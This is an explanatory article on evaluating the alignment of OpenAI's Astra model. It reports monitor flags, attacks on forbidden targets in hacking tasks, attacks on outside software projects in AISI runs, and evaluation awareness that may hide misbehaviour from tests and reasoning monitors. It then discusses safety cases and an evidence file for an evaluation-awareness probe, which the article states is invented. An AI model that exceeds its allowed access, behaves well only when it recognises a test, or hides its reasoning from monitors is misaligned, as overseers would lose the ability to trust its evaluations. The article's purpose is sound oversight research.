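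OpenAI released Astra partly because it respected restrictions better than Sol in tests, but some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. However, OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour only 47% as often as Sol's, flags would have fallen by the same 53% even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol.

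Tests based on actions avoid this problem. OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target in some very difficult hacking tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. The difference is large, but it comes from a narrow test. In another simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out that access more explicitly.

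Astra may also have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Its reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in 41.1% of its samples at one reasoning setting. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. When OpenAI compared only the coding tasks in which neither model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this comparison can exclude only awareness that the models put into words.

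Based on these results, OpenAI can reasonably expect fewer violations from Astra than from Sol in similar situations. The results are much weaker evidence that Astra has no hidden tendency to misbehave. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI won't tolerate further declines in monitorability without new ways to verify alignment. To enforce a commitment like this, a developer would need to specify which score matters and how far it may fall.

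### Safety cases for training

A safety case is one way to make such commitments explicit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines based on training models to behave well, containing them and monitoring them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines don't cover deployment. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, evaluated monitorability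 during training and before deployment, and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

The September guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. These thresholds are useful only if recognition is measured accurately. If developers counted how often a model mentioned being tested, it could pass by not mentioning tests it still recognised. Developers might prefer a probe that reads the model's activations, but they would need good evidence that it works.

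### An evidence file for an evaluation-awareness probe

Suppose a developer has run a model on 10,000 simulated office tasks to estimate how often it will take forbidden shortcuts in real use. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the estimate will be too low. The developer wants to use a linear probe to find and remove the runs in which this happened. The following results are invented, but they show what the developer would need to record.

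The file first defines the target state as the model treating its current task as a test. This excludes thoughts about testing as a topic and a general suspicion that something is odd. The file limits the probe to removing runs from this evaluation. This use requires the measurement claim, because the probe must respond to the model's recognition that it is being tested. It also requires the explanatory claim, because that recognition biases the estimate only if it changes the model's behaviour.

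To create labelled examples, the developer makes two versions of each training task, which differ by one line in a long document. One version reveals that the office's computers are simulated, and the other contains an equally surprising fact about real computers. Afterwards, the developer asks a copy of the model whether its actions will affect real people. In some pairs the answer doesn't change, perhaps because the model overlooked the line. The developer reports results with and without these pairs, since discarding them could make the probe look better than it is.

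The developer then tests other explanations for the probe's flags, using real tasks that contain clear evidence of being real. The first version of the probe flags 4% of tasks laid out like benchmark questions, 6% of tasks with bizarre requests, and 31% of tasks about debugging software tests. It is evidently responding partly to testing as a topic. The developer adds similar debugging tasks to the training data, and the rate for such tasks falls to 5% on a new set from a different source.

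Next, another team writes tasks in settings that are new to the probe. The AUROC is 0.94 for scheduling and 0.92 for finance, but only 0.63 for tasks in which several AI agents work together. Reporting only the average, 0.83, would hide this failure. The file therefore excludes tasks with several agents, and the 10,000 office runs contain none.

The developer sets the cut-off on one group of examples and measures error rates on another. The probe flags 850 of 1,000 cases with evidence of a test (85%) and 60 of 2,000 without it (3%). In the office evaluation, it flags 1,120 of the 10,000 runs. If the error rates are the same there, the share of runs in which the model recognised the test is:

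(0.112 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03) = 0.10

The model therefore recognised about 1,000 tests. The probe caught 850 of them and missed 150, which remain among the 8,880 unflagged runs. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 20 of these 8,880 runs, or 0.2%. In the worst case, it would have taken a shortcut in all 150 missed runs if it had not recognised the test, making the rate 170/8,880, or 1.9%. A developer who required a rate below 1% could not yet conclude that the model had passed. Removing flagged runs could also leave an easier mix of tasks, so the file lists the kinds of task the removed runs came from.

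An intervention can narrow this range. On a separate set of especially tempting tasks, the model takes shortcuts in 12% of runs without evidence of a test and 4% of runs with it. Steering against the probe's direction in the runs with evidence of a test raises the rate from 4% to 10%. Equally strong steering along directions for unrelated concepts leaves the rate between 3% and 5%, and none of the steering affects how well the model does legitimate work. This is good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. If all 150 missed runs involved tasks this tempting, recognition would have prevented about 150 × (0.12 − 0.04) = 12 shortcuts. The corrected rate would be 32/8,880, or about 0.4%, which is below the limit. This estimate assumes that recognition has a similar effect in the office tasks.

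The developer repeats the evaluation every month as the model changes. Each time, an audit team adds 200 new tasks with planted evidence of a test, without telling the probe's maintainers which ones they are. At its original detection rate, the probe should catch about 170. A count below 160 would occur by chance in about 2% of months at that rate, but in almost every month if the rate had fallen to 70%. Reviewers also read a random sample of unflagged runs to look for forms of test recognition that the planted evidence doesn't cover.

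Finally, the file states when the developer must stop using the probe. The developer must stop if the probe catches fewer than 160 of the planted cases. It must also stop if the score is used to train the model or choose between versions, because the model's activations could then change in ways that lower the score without making the model recognise fewer tests. If the base model or type of task changes, the developer must suspend the probe until it has repeated the earlier tests. While the probe is out of use, the developer can't assume that the model recognises no tests. The office evaluation no longer counts as evidence for release, and the developer reviews any release that has relied on the probe since its last successful audit.
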